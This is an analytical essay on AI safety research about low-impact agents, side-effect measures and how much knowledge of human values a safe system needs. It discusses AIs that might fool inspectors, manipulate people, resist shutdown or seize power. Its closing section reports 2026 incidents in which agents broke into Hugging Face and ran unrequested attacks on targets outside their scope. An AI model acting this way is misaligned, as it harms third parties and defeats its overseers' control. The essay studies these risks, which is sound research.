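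Mindermann and Armstrong state a premise of this kind explicitly in another setting. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of applying a "planner" to a reward function. The planner includes everything about how the person turns wants into actions, including biases. Applying the planner to the reward function takes only a short program, so the behaviour can't be much more complex than the two together. Nobody has written the corresponding program for turning a value system into a rule about side effects.

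Part of that program would be ordinary facts. If a woman only wants people to be happy, her values fit on one line, but a rule covering every side effect she would mind is very long, because it has to deal with serotonin, sleep, friendship and unemployment. An AI that understands biology and economics could work out most of this without help, so the rule's length would add very little work for the designers. But the AI couldn't work out how much unhappiness counts as a small amount, or whose unhappiness counts. The hidden premise is therefore fairly plausible for a system that already understands the world well, and much less plausible for one that doesn't.

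### Making the rule shorter by making it wider

Yudkowsky suggests a way to get a short description without finding the 50 facts. He points out that a library containing every possible book holds less information than a library with only one book. If each book has a million characters drawn from a set of 32, specifying one particular book takes 5 million bits, but a single sentence can specify the set of all such books. He argues that "any impact" may similarly be a simpler idea than "bad impact" or "important impact". The wider category includes everything people care about, so nobody has to specify exactly which impacts those are.

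The cost is that a wider category forbids more. Suppose a cancer drug could change any of 10,000 measurable quantities in a patient's blood, and people care about 50 of them:

| Rule | Description | Drugs it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Change none of the 10,000 | One sentence | None |
| Change none of them by more than 20% | One sentence and a number somebody has to choose | Some, including drugs that do harm through small changes |
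| Change none of the 50 that matter | About 450 bits to pick the 50 out of the 10,000 | Any that leave those 50 alone |

From the last rule to the first, the rules become simpler and protect more value systems, including those of hypothetical people who care deeply about some obscure enzyme. They also permit fewer drugs, and the first rule, which requires universal agreement, permits none.

The description doesn't get steadily shorter as the reference set grows, though. A library that contains a random half of all possible books takes far more information to describe than a library with one book, because the description has to record whether each possible book is included. Adding one neighbour's concern for mice to the reference set, and then another's concern for beetles, probably makes the description longer at first. It gets shorter only once a phrase like "any living thing" covers all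 the additions.

Yudkowsky would have the AI minimise its side effects and check the remaining ones with its operators. This permits more while keeping the rule to one sentence, but the operators have to answer questions instead of describing their preferences in advance. If the AI has to ask about every change to the 10,000 quantities, they may have to answer 10,000 questions.

### Learning "important" or understanding "big"

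Paul Christiano thought designers might not have to describe the rule. In a discussion with Yudkowsky under Arbital's article on low impact, he proposed an agent that avoids changing a variable if it predicts that a person, when asked, would call the change problematic, and that is cautious when unsure. He thought that machine learning had a much better track record than working things out by hand, and that low impact didn't seem to have a clean theoretical definition.

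He also argued that learning should do at least as well as a hand-written measure. Suppose an agent can't learn the concept of an important change but can learn the simpler concept of a big change, and 1% of big changes are important. The agent can then at least predict that any big change has a 1% chance of being important, so its predictions should be no worse than if its designers had given it only a measure of big changes.

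Yudkowsky had two reasons for wanting to understand "big change" first. He expected designers of the first powerful systems to limit the systems' intelligence and use known algorithms, so such a system can't be assumed to learn whatever it needs. And if low impact has an understandable core, understanding it can make designers more confident about how the system will treat options it has never had before. A system trained blindly on examples might learn a peculiar version of the idea that fails on an unusual case, much as a pattern of static can fool an image classifier.

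Elsewhere he gives the example of an AI that learns the category "person" from cases that don't include a frozen brain. By most natural measures, such a brain is more like a rock than a living woman, so the AI would probably conclude that it isn't a person. People who want the AI to be careful with the brain have reasons that played no role in any of the training examples.

He was also worried about false alarms. He imagined a team of ten checkers, each able to do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 in total. If the agent ranks a catastrophic change 1,000th on its list of possible problems, one day of checking would miss it. The team would reach it on the third day if they kept going, so how serious this is depends on how long the agent can wait. A three-day wait is acceptable for a single plan to cure cancer, but impractical for an agent that makes a new plan every minute.

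Christiano's argument seems right about average accuracy, but an agent that searches for plans can make rare mistakes common. Suppose the agent wrongly approves one plan in 10,000. If it compares a million plans, it will approve about 100 dangerous ones, and it may prefer one of those because it gets more done. Christiano recognised this, and considered the shift from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one that might make its plans look low-impact. He thought he and Yudkowsky might agree about what the final system should look like and differ only in which parts of the work they emphasised. Krakovna's 2019 slides for the Future of Life Institute still listed a version of their question as open, asking whether it is useful to measure side effects or whether an agent can just learn to avoid them with people's help.

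### What behaviour leaves undecided

Mindermann and Armstrong's result that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a person wants may seem to rule out learning the simpler rule as well. It holds even for an observer who can already predict everything the person will do and who prefers simple explanations. Suppose a woman puts fresh flowers in a vase every morning. Here are three explanations:

- She wants flowers in the vase and acts fairly rationally.
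- She wants the vase empty and always does the opposite of what would be rational.
- She wants nothing, and this is simply how she behaves.

The second explanation is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. The third is probably simpler than either.

A full value learner that believed the second explanation would keep her vase empty. A low-impact agent would leave the vase alone under either of the first two explanations, because Armstrong and Levinstein's measure treats gains and losses alike. The simpler low-impact rule therefore avoids part of the problem.

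It doesn't rule out the third explanation, under which nothing matters and the agent may smash the vase. The observer also can't ensure safety by protecting every reward function that fits her behaviour, because all reward functions fit it, including one that penalises yellow lights. Protecting them all leads back to universal agreement.

The designers therefore have to add what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, a claim about people's wants or rationality that observation can't establish. A weak one might be enough here. "People care, one way or the other, about the things they put effort into" rules out the third explanation without separating the first from the second. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few minimal assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when he is being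 irrational, so people must already share some such assumptions.

Christiano's agent avoids the theorem differently, because it only has to predict what a person would say about a change. What people say is behaviour, and the theorem does not rule out knowing behaviour perfectly. However, the agent also copies people's mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which people's judgements of their own values varied with the order of the questions, and an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Collecting more answers would average out random errors but not systematic ones.

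### Asking before acting

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) works out which questions about side effects an agent needs to ask. The agent sorts features of its environment into those it may change, those it must not change, and those whose status is unknown. It leaves the unknown ones alone until someone gives it permission to change them.

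In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Two slower routes each require moving a box and opening a door, and a fourth, the slowest, requires only opening the door. The robot first finds the best route assuming it may change anything, and notes that this route dirties the carpet. It then finds the best route that spares the carpet, notes what that route changes, and continues until it finds no new changes.

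The method identifies four relevant features: the carpet, the door and two boxes. A third box and another door are irrelevant, because no set of answers would give the robot a reason to disturb them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method finds every route that could be the best under some set of answers. It also saves a lot of computation, and in this example it could skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four features.

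If the robot can ask only a limited number of questions, it chooses them to minimise its worst-case regret. Suppose it knows a safe detour worth 2, a route through a door worth 5 and a route across a carpet worth 10, and it can ask whether it may open the door or whether it may cross the carpet, but not both. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits and the door would have been fine. It then takes the detour and gets 2 instead of 5, a regret of 3. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off limits and the carpet would have been fine, a regret of 8, so it should ask about the carpet.

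Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considered a robot that doesn't know any safe route and must find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In one of their examples, recast here with furniture, two routes both cross a rug, then one moves a chair and the other moves a table. The robot estimates a 50% chance that it may cross the rug, and a 60% chance each that it may move the chair or the table. If it asks about the rug first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. If it starts with the chair because permission is likelier, it needs 2.24.

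On these results, the number of questions depends on how many side effects would be useful for the task, not on how much people care about in total. The robot with the switch needs to ask at most four questions, whether its owner's values contain 1,000 facts or a million. This supports Armstrong's claim, at least for a robot with one job. A robot with thousands of jobs would come across many more features, although it could remember earlier answers. In the worst case, it has to ask about every unknown feature.

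The assumptions are demanding: the robot has a perfect model of its surroundings, somebody has given it a list of features that its owner understands, and permission to change one feature doesn't depend on the others. Zhang and colleagues note that real permissions can be conditional. An owner might allow open interior doors only while the exterior doors stay closed. Ten doors with independent permissions take ten questions, but if every combination of open and closed doors could need its own permission, there are 1,024 to ask about.

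Another example is a cat that escapes because a robot left a door open. If the list of features includes the door but not the cat, the owner may agree to leaving the door open without thinking of the cat.

### Reading preferences from a room

An agent might also learn something about people's preferences without asking any questions, from clues like the label on a bucket that somebody has kept for ten years. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) tested this with a robot that enters a room where Alice has been living. For each set of preferences she might have, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the past courses of action that would have left the room as it is now. It then looks for the preferences that make the room's present state most probable.

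For example, suppose somebody who doesn't care about vases would break one on 50% of her trips across the room, and somebody who does care would break it on 5%. If the vase is intact after one trip, the odds that she cares roughly double. If it is still intact after ten trips, the odds are about 600 times what they were at the start.

The experimenters compared this with relative reachability, which penalises the agent for putting states out of reach:

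| Test | Relative reachability | Preferences read from the room |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Passes | Passes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Passes | Passes |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Passes |
| Put a new battery in the train, with a reward for keeping it running | Passes only with a small penalty | Passes |
| Put a new battery in the train, without such a reward | Fails | Passes |
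| Avoid a vase that Alice had no reason to go near | Passes | Fails |

Relative reachability fails the harder battery test because it penalises using up a battery, which is irreversible, even though Alice would want it used. The learned preferences fail the distant vase test because the vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered paths on which she would have broken the vase, and so it avoided the vase. Similarly, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it isn't there because of anything they did, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues say this limitation matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable systems.

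One result supports the view that restraint is easier to learn than goals. When the experimenters had the algorithm assume that Alice had been in the room for much longer than she had, it still learned what to avoid but got worse at learning what to do. A vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it, while picking only two apples in all that time suggests that she doesn't want apples much.

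Shah and colleagues also suggest separating Alice's task from the "frame", the things she preserves whatever she is doing, such as unbroken vases. If several people with different goals had used the room, the frame would be what they had in common. Their agreement would then help an agent find the rule, which is a more practical use of agreement than treating it as evidence that the rule is short.

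No one had to answer questions in these experiments, but the designers supplied a lot of information. They gave the robot a perfect model of its small world and hand-written features such as the number of broken vases. They also assumed that Alice is roughly rational, which is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense. Without this assumption, the robot could not rule out that Alice had spent years trying to break the vase and failing, since the room would look the same.

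### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

The experiments involve one person and a few features. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proves more general limits on how quickly people and AIs can come to agree. There are M objectives, each of which gives a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task, and N participants, some human and some artificial. They exchange messages about the value they expect each objective to have. They have agreed when, for every objective, their expectations differ by at most ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ. The participants may start with different beliefs, but they are perfectly rational and can do any amount of computation. The number of messages they need is then at most of the order of

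MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states in the largest task. Nayebi also shows that for some objectives no method can manage with fewer bits than the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

The main obstacle is D, the number of states, in the first formula. A task with 100 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, so even ideal participants could never finish if they needed anything like that many messages. For participants with limited computing power and noisy messages, the upper bounds are exponentially worse. Nayebi cites an earlier result showing that if two participants begin with the same beliefs, the number of messages doesn't depend on D.

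If a simpler rule reduced the number of objectives from 1,000 to 50, the minimum would fall by a factor of 20 and the second term of the upper bound by a factor of 8,000. If a thousand people already agreed about the rule, an AI might only have to reach agreement with one of them, which would reduce N from 1,001 to 2 and N² from about a million to 4. People's agreement about the rule could therefore help more than its shortness does.

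These figures are only a rough guide. The minimum applies to objectives that Nayebi constructed to be difficult, with no overlap between them, whereas real side effects overlap a lot. An owner who says that wet paint on the carpet matters has also told the robot something about ink. The participants could also agree on an estimate that is wrong.

### Getting the system to act on the rule

Two participants can agree on how much a vase matters without either of them protecting it. The effort needed to turn that agreement into protection varies greatly between designs.

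The 2018 experiments of Zhang and colleagues needed almost no preference information. The designers add a constraint to the planning problem that the expected number of visits to any state with a forbidden or unknown change must be 0. As long as the robot's model is right, it can't choose a forbidden plan, however many features are forbidden or unknown. But this method can become intractable in large worlds, and approximate methods may not guarantee safety.

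Shah and colleagues add the inferred preferences to the task reward and tune their relative weight. The two often conflict, since Alice usually prefers the room as it is and the task requires changing it somewhat. A robot that has correctly learned that vases matter will still break one if the task reward has too much weight.

Designers can't write a constraint of the first kind into a large neural network and be sure that the system's plans obey it. Some people think making such a system care about a rule takes roughly the same effort whether the rule is short or long, so a shorter rule would save little of the hardest work.

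### Reasons to want fewer models of people

All three measures treat information about people as something designers have to supply, but it may also be dangerous for a system to have. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar (DeepMind) and Garrabrant (MIRI) call for more work on systems that don't model people at all, not even what they want or would approve of.

One reason Kumar and Garrabrant give for avoiding human models is that they make it harder to check a system's work. Suppose people inspect a transit network that an AI has designed for a new city. If the AI knows nothing about human judgement, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good, since that could be easier to produce. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests. As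 her score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well she knows the subject.

Programming errors could also do more harm in a system that knows what people value. If somebody types a plus instead of a minus in U = u − μR, the agent will seek impact instead of avoiding it. It will then try to disturb whatever R includes, which could be bad enough if R consists of facts like the rotation of Io, and worse if R consists of the things people care about most.

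Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system with a good model of people is close to one that manipulates them, and that if an AI cares about people's values, other agents can threaten those values to influence it. A detailed enough model of a person might be capable of suffering. It might also behave like an agent with goals of its own, though they think such a model adds only a little to that risk.

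The kind of information seems to matter as much as the amount. Christiano's agent does badly on the first worry because it learns how people judge side effects, which could help it fool them when they judge its plans. An AI given a list of 50 quantities in the blood that a drug must not change would learn very little about how to fool a doctor.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult. The task of designing a transit network is hard to specify without describing the people who will use it, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. Kumar and Garrabrant count impact measures among the approaches that don't rely on human models, but say these measures make most sense for agents that act directly in the world, which probably need human models anyway. A further objection is that people who supervise a system's reasoning inevitably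 teach it about themselves, and giving up this supervision could reduce safety more than keeping the system ignorant of people would increase it.

They conclude that designers should decide early on either to model people very well or not to model them at all. Armstrong's simplified preferences fall between the two. To keep most of the benefits of both, a designer could write down a short list of things to protect and never let the system learn from people's reactions to its plans. But like any blacklist, the list couldn't protect anything its author forgot.

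## Whether the requirement grows with the system's power

A short list of things to protect may be enough for a robot that can only push boxes and open doors, but a system that could redesign a city's water supply can damage far more things that nobody thought to list. By 2021 Armstrong had come to believe that restricted designs save hardly any work for very powerful systems. He argued that such a system must learn so much about human preferences to do even a small task safely that its designers might as well teach it the rest.

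### Strawberries and tea

Armstrong was answering people who want to solve alignment in two stages, first finding out how to make a powerful AI do anything at all safely and then pointing it at human values. Yudkowsky's test for the first stage is to have the AI put on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level. Nobody can do this today, so an AI that managed it would have to be very powerful. If it did so without twisting the meaning of "strawberry" or killing everyone, its designers would seem to have a safe and powerful system that contains no information about what makes a life go well.

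Armstrong agreed that an AI that passed would probably be aligned, unless it was only pretending or somebody had locked it in a box with its materials. But he thought it could pass only if it already understood human values. His argument has four steps:

1. A powerful system that nobody has boxed in has to affect the world. It may order supplies, people react to the news that it exists, and small disturbances grow.
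2. Its designers want it to avoid large or dangerous effects, but which effects count as large or dangerous depends on human values.
3. Every choice therefore trades some effects against others, and the system needs a good understanding of human values to make acceptable trades.
4. Some options lead to situations unlike any that people have judged before. The system has to estimate how people would value these situations, if only to avoid them.

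Suppose the AI builds a swarm of tiny robots to assemble the strawberries. When it has finished, it has to decide who, if anyone, may use the swarm. Neither destroying the swarm nor leaving it behind is obviously neutral, because destroying it deprives hospitals of a useful tool and leaving it behind gives it to whoever finds it first.

In the discussion that followed, Armstrong granted that a superintelligence could make a cup of tea without destroying the world. But he felt it would need so many human preferences to work out the acceptable trade-offs that "very little remains to define full alignment".

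This doesn't strictly contradict what he wrote in 2019, since specifying a restricted design could still be easier, if only slightly, than writing a utility function fit to run the world. The systems also differ, because an oracle that picks from a list of company names has few ways to affect anything, whereas the strawberry AI could rebuild the planet and has to choose not to.

The first three steps show only that a system needs to know the preferences that bear on the trade-offs it faces. A tea-making robot should know that people mind being scalded and may be fond of a particular cup, but it doesn't obviously need a view on whether promises to the dead are binding. To conclude that a powerful system needs to know nearly all of human values, Armstrong must also assume that its options affect nearly everything people care about.

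The fourth step became his main research interest. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes the problem as extending a concept sensibly to new situations, such as deciding what "mass" means after physicists discover special relativity, or whether "hot dog" covers a new combination of sausage and bread. Armstrong thought that this skill and some basic information about human values would be almost enough for alignment, even for very powerful systems. So although he believed a powerful system must end up with most of human values, he didn't think its designers had to write most of them down.

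### When luck becomes choice

The best support for the missing premise came from another participant. Armstrong had listed chaotic changes in the weather and shifts in planetary orbits as large effects that people don't care about. The participant replied that people leave the weather to luck only because they can't control it. Suppose an AI wants an apple to fall off a table and sees that running a fan for a few minutes will do this, but only by subtly steering a hurricane. The AI would then have chosen where the hurricane goes, unlike somebody who switches on a fan to cool a room.

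Armstrong answered that people would still be mostly indifferent to changes that kept the general pattern, such as the same weather arriving six days later. That may be true of light rain, but a hurricane that arrives six days later can hit different ships, and an AI that could foresee this would have to decide whether it mattered.

Greater power also gives a system more ways to do its task. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a robot that had to turn off a switch needed to ask about at most four features of its surroundings. If it could also tunnel through the wall, cut off the street's electricity or persuade a neighbour to flip the switch, its owner would have to decide whether those methods were acceptable too. Designers could forbid all but the familiar methods, but they would then lose much of the benefit of the extra power.

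### An assistant who asks

Rohin Shah accepted that any realistic safe AI would contain some information about human values, but he thought this was a very weak conclusion. He pointed out that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, already contained a great deal of such information, possibly more than he did. He saw no reason to build in all of human values when a system could act as a well-motivated person would when working for somebody else. For example, an assistant who doesn't know whether her employer wants to sell his house or rent it out can ask him, so she doesn't need a theory of his whole life.

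Armstrong replied that knowing when to ask already takes a lot of knowledge. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is normally a pointless question, but it is vital if a cat is trapped between the machine and the wall. The machine also has to phrase its questions to bring out what people really prefer, and interpret the answers. He added that an AI whose only motive was to obey a rule about feedback might fill the universe with pseudo-humans who always gave it feedback.

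The cat example shows that the assistant needs broad, but not necessarily complete, knowledge. It has to recognise that people may object to a crushed cat, but it can ask how much a cat's comfort counts against a person's. The pseudo-humans are a problem of motivation, because an AI could know that nobody wanted them.

Another participant pointed out that a well-meaning woman can help a man without knowing what he would want after ideal reflection, and that she could probably help an alien too, with some mistakes but no catastrophes. Armstrong doubted this for a sufficiently strange alien, because she would read human assumptions into everything it said. The reply was that she should first learn how the alien's mind works and be very conservative until she had.

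Armstrong conceded that an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values, if it knows enough to work out the rest as needed. He doubted that a system of questions could supply this starting knowledge by itself. This disagreement is much narrower than his remark about the tea suggests.

### One motive for many norms

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought Armstrong was measuring the wrong thing. He imagined an AI that watches a lot of YouTube videos and forms a decent concept of what people widely regard as uncontroversial. The designers then edit its motivation so that it wants to act in line with that concept. If human norms were twice as complicated, the AI would have to watch more videos, but the edit would be no harder.

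Byrnes compared two requests that Alice might make of a personal assistant. In the first, she asks it to help as much as possible, provided that it is very careful to avoid anything she would consider catastrophic and does nothing when in doubt. In the second, she asks it to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximize it in every situation, however bizarre. Byrnes thought the first was basically doable, while the second was extremely hard and far more likely to end in catastrophe if anyone made a mistake.

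This is a good reply to the claim that designers might as well make the second request. The AI may need to know almost as much for the first request as for the second, but the designers don't need to do nearly as much work for it.

Armstrong objected that an AI can get ordinary results by extraordinary means. For example, it might make a normal-looking video to persuade someone to do something reasonable, but choose the colour scheme because it hypnotises that particular viewer. Byrnes answered that Armstrong was picturing a system trained to earn good marks from human graders. He agreed that such a system would probably learn to look well behaved, but said he had never meant to rely on that method. He wanted to set the AI's motive directly, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably in a large neural network.

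Even after a successful edit, a more powerful AI would compare more plans and so wrongly approve a larger number of dangerous ones, as with the agent Christiano proposed. The effort required may not depend on how complicated the norms are, but a more powerful AI needs a more accurate concept of them.

In a third reply, a commenter accepted that safety requires "significant engagement with human values" but thought neutral effects might be easier to recognise than improvements. Almost anyone can see that moving a parked bicycle half a metre makes no difference, while people could argue about whether a playground would be better than the car park. Armstrong answered that an act can be neutral overall because its good and bad effects balance, and that the AI has to understand both to recognise this. An agent could avoid weighing them by acting only when each effect was negligible, but the further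 ahead it could predict, the fewer of its actions would meet this condition.

### Choosing between two successors

Armstrong offered a harder case, in which an AI knows that its actions will lead people to deploy one new AI design instead of another, and either design will put the world in a situation it has never been in before.

Shah thought the AI should tell people about the choice, give them true and useful information about the consequences, and let them decide. If it can predict that their answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how they would like to be asked. If that doesn't help, it can pick at random or take an average. If there is no time to ask, it should make its best guess.

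Byrnes would have the AI treat "pushing the world into uncharted territory" as unacceptable by default. If its only plan for stopping global warming did that, it could send its operators a data dump, which they would inspect before deciding whether to allow the plan. Its ordinary motives must not control what goes into the dump, or it might slant the contents to get permission.

Both answers seem right when people can understand the two designs. When they can't, the AI has to choose which few facts to report out of millions, as an oracle does when it reports on a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals. But even a complete account of human values might not help much, because the greater difficulty may be predicting what the new designs will do. An AI with perfect values could still choose a design that would cause a disaster neither it nor its operators can foresee.

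Asking also takes time. Byrnes accepted that operators shouldn't put such an AI in charge of a car or an electricity grid, at least at first, because doing nothing there is dangerous.

### A message from a friend

Wei Dai, another participant, raised the problem of persuasion. In his example, a friend sends you a new moral argument that bears on a decision you are about to make. Your AI reads it first and suspects that a hostile AI has persuaded your friend and is now trying to persuade you. Your AI has to decide whether to show you the message.

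Shah said the AI should explain its worry, make sure you understand the risk, and follow your decision. Dai thought this would leave people with two bad choices unless AIs could distinguish sound philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade. Incautious people would read philosophical messages and be misled, while cautious people would discard them and could no longer discuss philosophy with anyone.

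Shah hoped an AI could at least warn you that the message was one-sided. It might tell you that a different message would have convinced you of the opposite, and ask whether you still wanted to read this one. Dai replied that people fall for bad counterarguments too, so an AI could give the same warning about nearly every argument, and reading its counterarguments might be no safer than reading the message.

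They also disagreed about whether this was a failure to know human values. Shah had been defending his view against cases where an AI doesn't know which outcomes are bad, such as injecting you with heroin because you will want more afterwards, or making it impossible for you to leave Earth because it guesses you would rather stay than explore space. In the persuasion case, the AI may know that you don't want to be manipulated but be unable to tell whether someone is manipulating you. Dai didn't find the distinction clear, since people may not know enough about their own values either.

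If a machine wrote ten thousand versions of the message and sent the one most likely to move you, an AI could discover this without a moral theory. That would be a good reason for suspicion, but the chosen version might still contain a sound argument, and to judge whether it does, the AI has to reason about morality itself. This looks like the strongest case for Armstrong's view, because the attack targets the judgement that Shah's assistant relies on.

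Shah put the chance that AI persuasion leads to an existential catastrophe at very roughly one in a thousand. He thought alignment failure was about 100 times as likely, whereas Dai thought it was one to five times as likely. Shah warned that his numbers were made up. He accepted another of Dai's examples, in which a person who is unsure what she values is easier to threaten. If she knew that happy lives could make up for suffering, threats to create suffering would have less power over her. Shah agreed that in such cases full knowledge of human values could prevent some serious harms that a merely well-motivated system could not.

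### Knowing and being moved

Language models have improved greatly since that exchange. They can explain why a trapped cat matters, and in OpenAI's survey a model's rankings of answers to contentious questions matched people's about 80% of the time. Much of the knowledge that Armstrong's third step requires is therefore already available for ordinary situations, but not necessarily for the unfamiliar ones in his fourth step. It is still unclear whether a system will act on what it knows.

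Joe Carlsmith published *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* in November 2025, shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. He thinks current training methods may well produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives. He also accepts that an AI that optimised the distant future extremely hard for slightly wrong values would probably create a world people would find almost worthless. But he thinks designers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world.

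He points out that even an AI with exactly the right long-term values would probably take over if it easily could, because it could then do more good. This seriously undermines the idea that a system with most of our preferences is close to being safe. Such a system might refuse to shut down because it cared about the right things. A restricted design needs a separate reason to hold back, which no amount of additional information about human values can provide.

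Carlsmith argues that an AI's reason for not seizing power doesn't have to be perfectly human. He imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. If honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty may do the same for the second, as long as the two concepts agree about the options it actually faces. Similarly, two friends may disagree about whether some bizarre imaginary case involves a lie and still agree about what counts as a lie in almost every case that comes up at work.

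Carlsmith thinks small errors should be less dangerous when an AI is rejecting rogue options, because that task is more like recognising cats than generating the most cat-like image possible. A program can identify cats in new photographs even if its concept of a cat is a little odd, but the oddities would matter much more if it had to generate that image.

The comparison has a weakness, which he partly acknowledges. An AI that pursues a difficult goal may search through plans until it finds one that its idea of honesty fails to exclude, even though it never tries to maximise honesty, whereas photographs of cats don't search for gaps in the program. If the AI has thousands of easy ways to take over, a rule against lying removes only some of them. Strengthening the rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because an AI with an extreme aversion to breaking it may be useless.

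So the requirement grows with power on Carlsmith's account too, but a more powerful AI needs more reliable restraint, not knowledge of more human preferences. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still limit and which could help with research on safer successors. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on the restraint of smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives. He also doesn't think good instructions make moral reasoning unnecessary. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats that ability as an important topic in its own right, and an AI would need something like it to judge the message from Dai's friend.

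### Agents that exceeded their authority

Carlsmith's hope depends on stronger systems following instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025 did. Two events in 2026 make that harder to assume. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

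There are at least four possible reasons why an agent might exceed its authority:

| Reason | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know that people would mind | It thinks nobody cares who reads a private file | Teaching it more about human values |
| It doesn't know the limit | Nobody told it which servers it may use | Clearer instructions |
| It is wrong about the facts | It takes a real company for part of an exercise | Better information about its situation |
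| It knows all this and goes ahead | It wants to finish the task | Changing its motivation |

Only the first is a lack of knowledge about values, and it seems the least likely explanation for the break-in. A model that can plan an attack on other people's computers has almost certainly read that people object to such attacks. But the break-in alone doesn't prove that the agents knew they shouldn't do it. Researchers could test this by describing the same action to the same model in a separate conversation and asking whether its instructions allowed it. If the model nearly always said no, but often took the action anyway when it had a task to finish, more information about human values would be unlikely to help.

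A British government test bears on whether the problem grows with power. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity filters for Astra. The increase is worrying, but it may partly reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness, since the older model may have attempted more attacks than it completed.

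These cases give little support to Armstrong's claim that a safe system needs nearly all of human values, because the agents broke rules that take very little knowledge of values to state. They are a bigger problem for Byrnes's view. The effort needed to give a system one simple motive may not depend on how complicated human norms are, but it's possible that nobody currently knows how to do it. Shah's well-motivated assistant would have asked before breaking into another company, and these agents apparently didn't, although they could probably have explained why they should.
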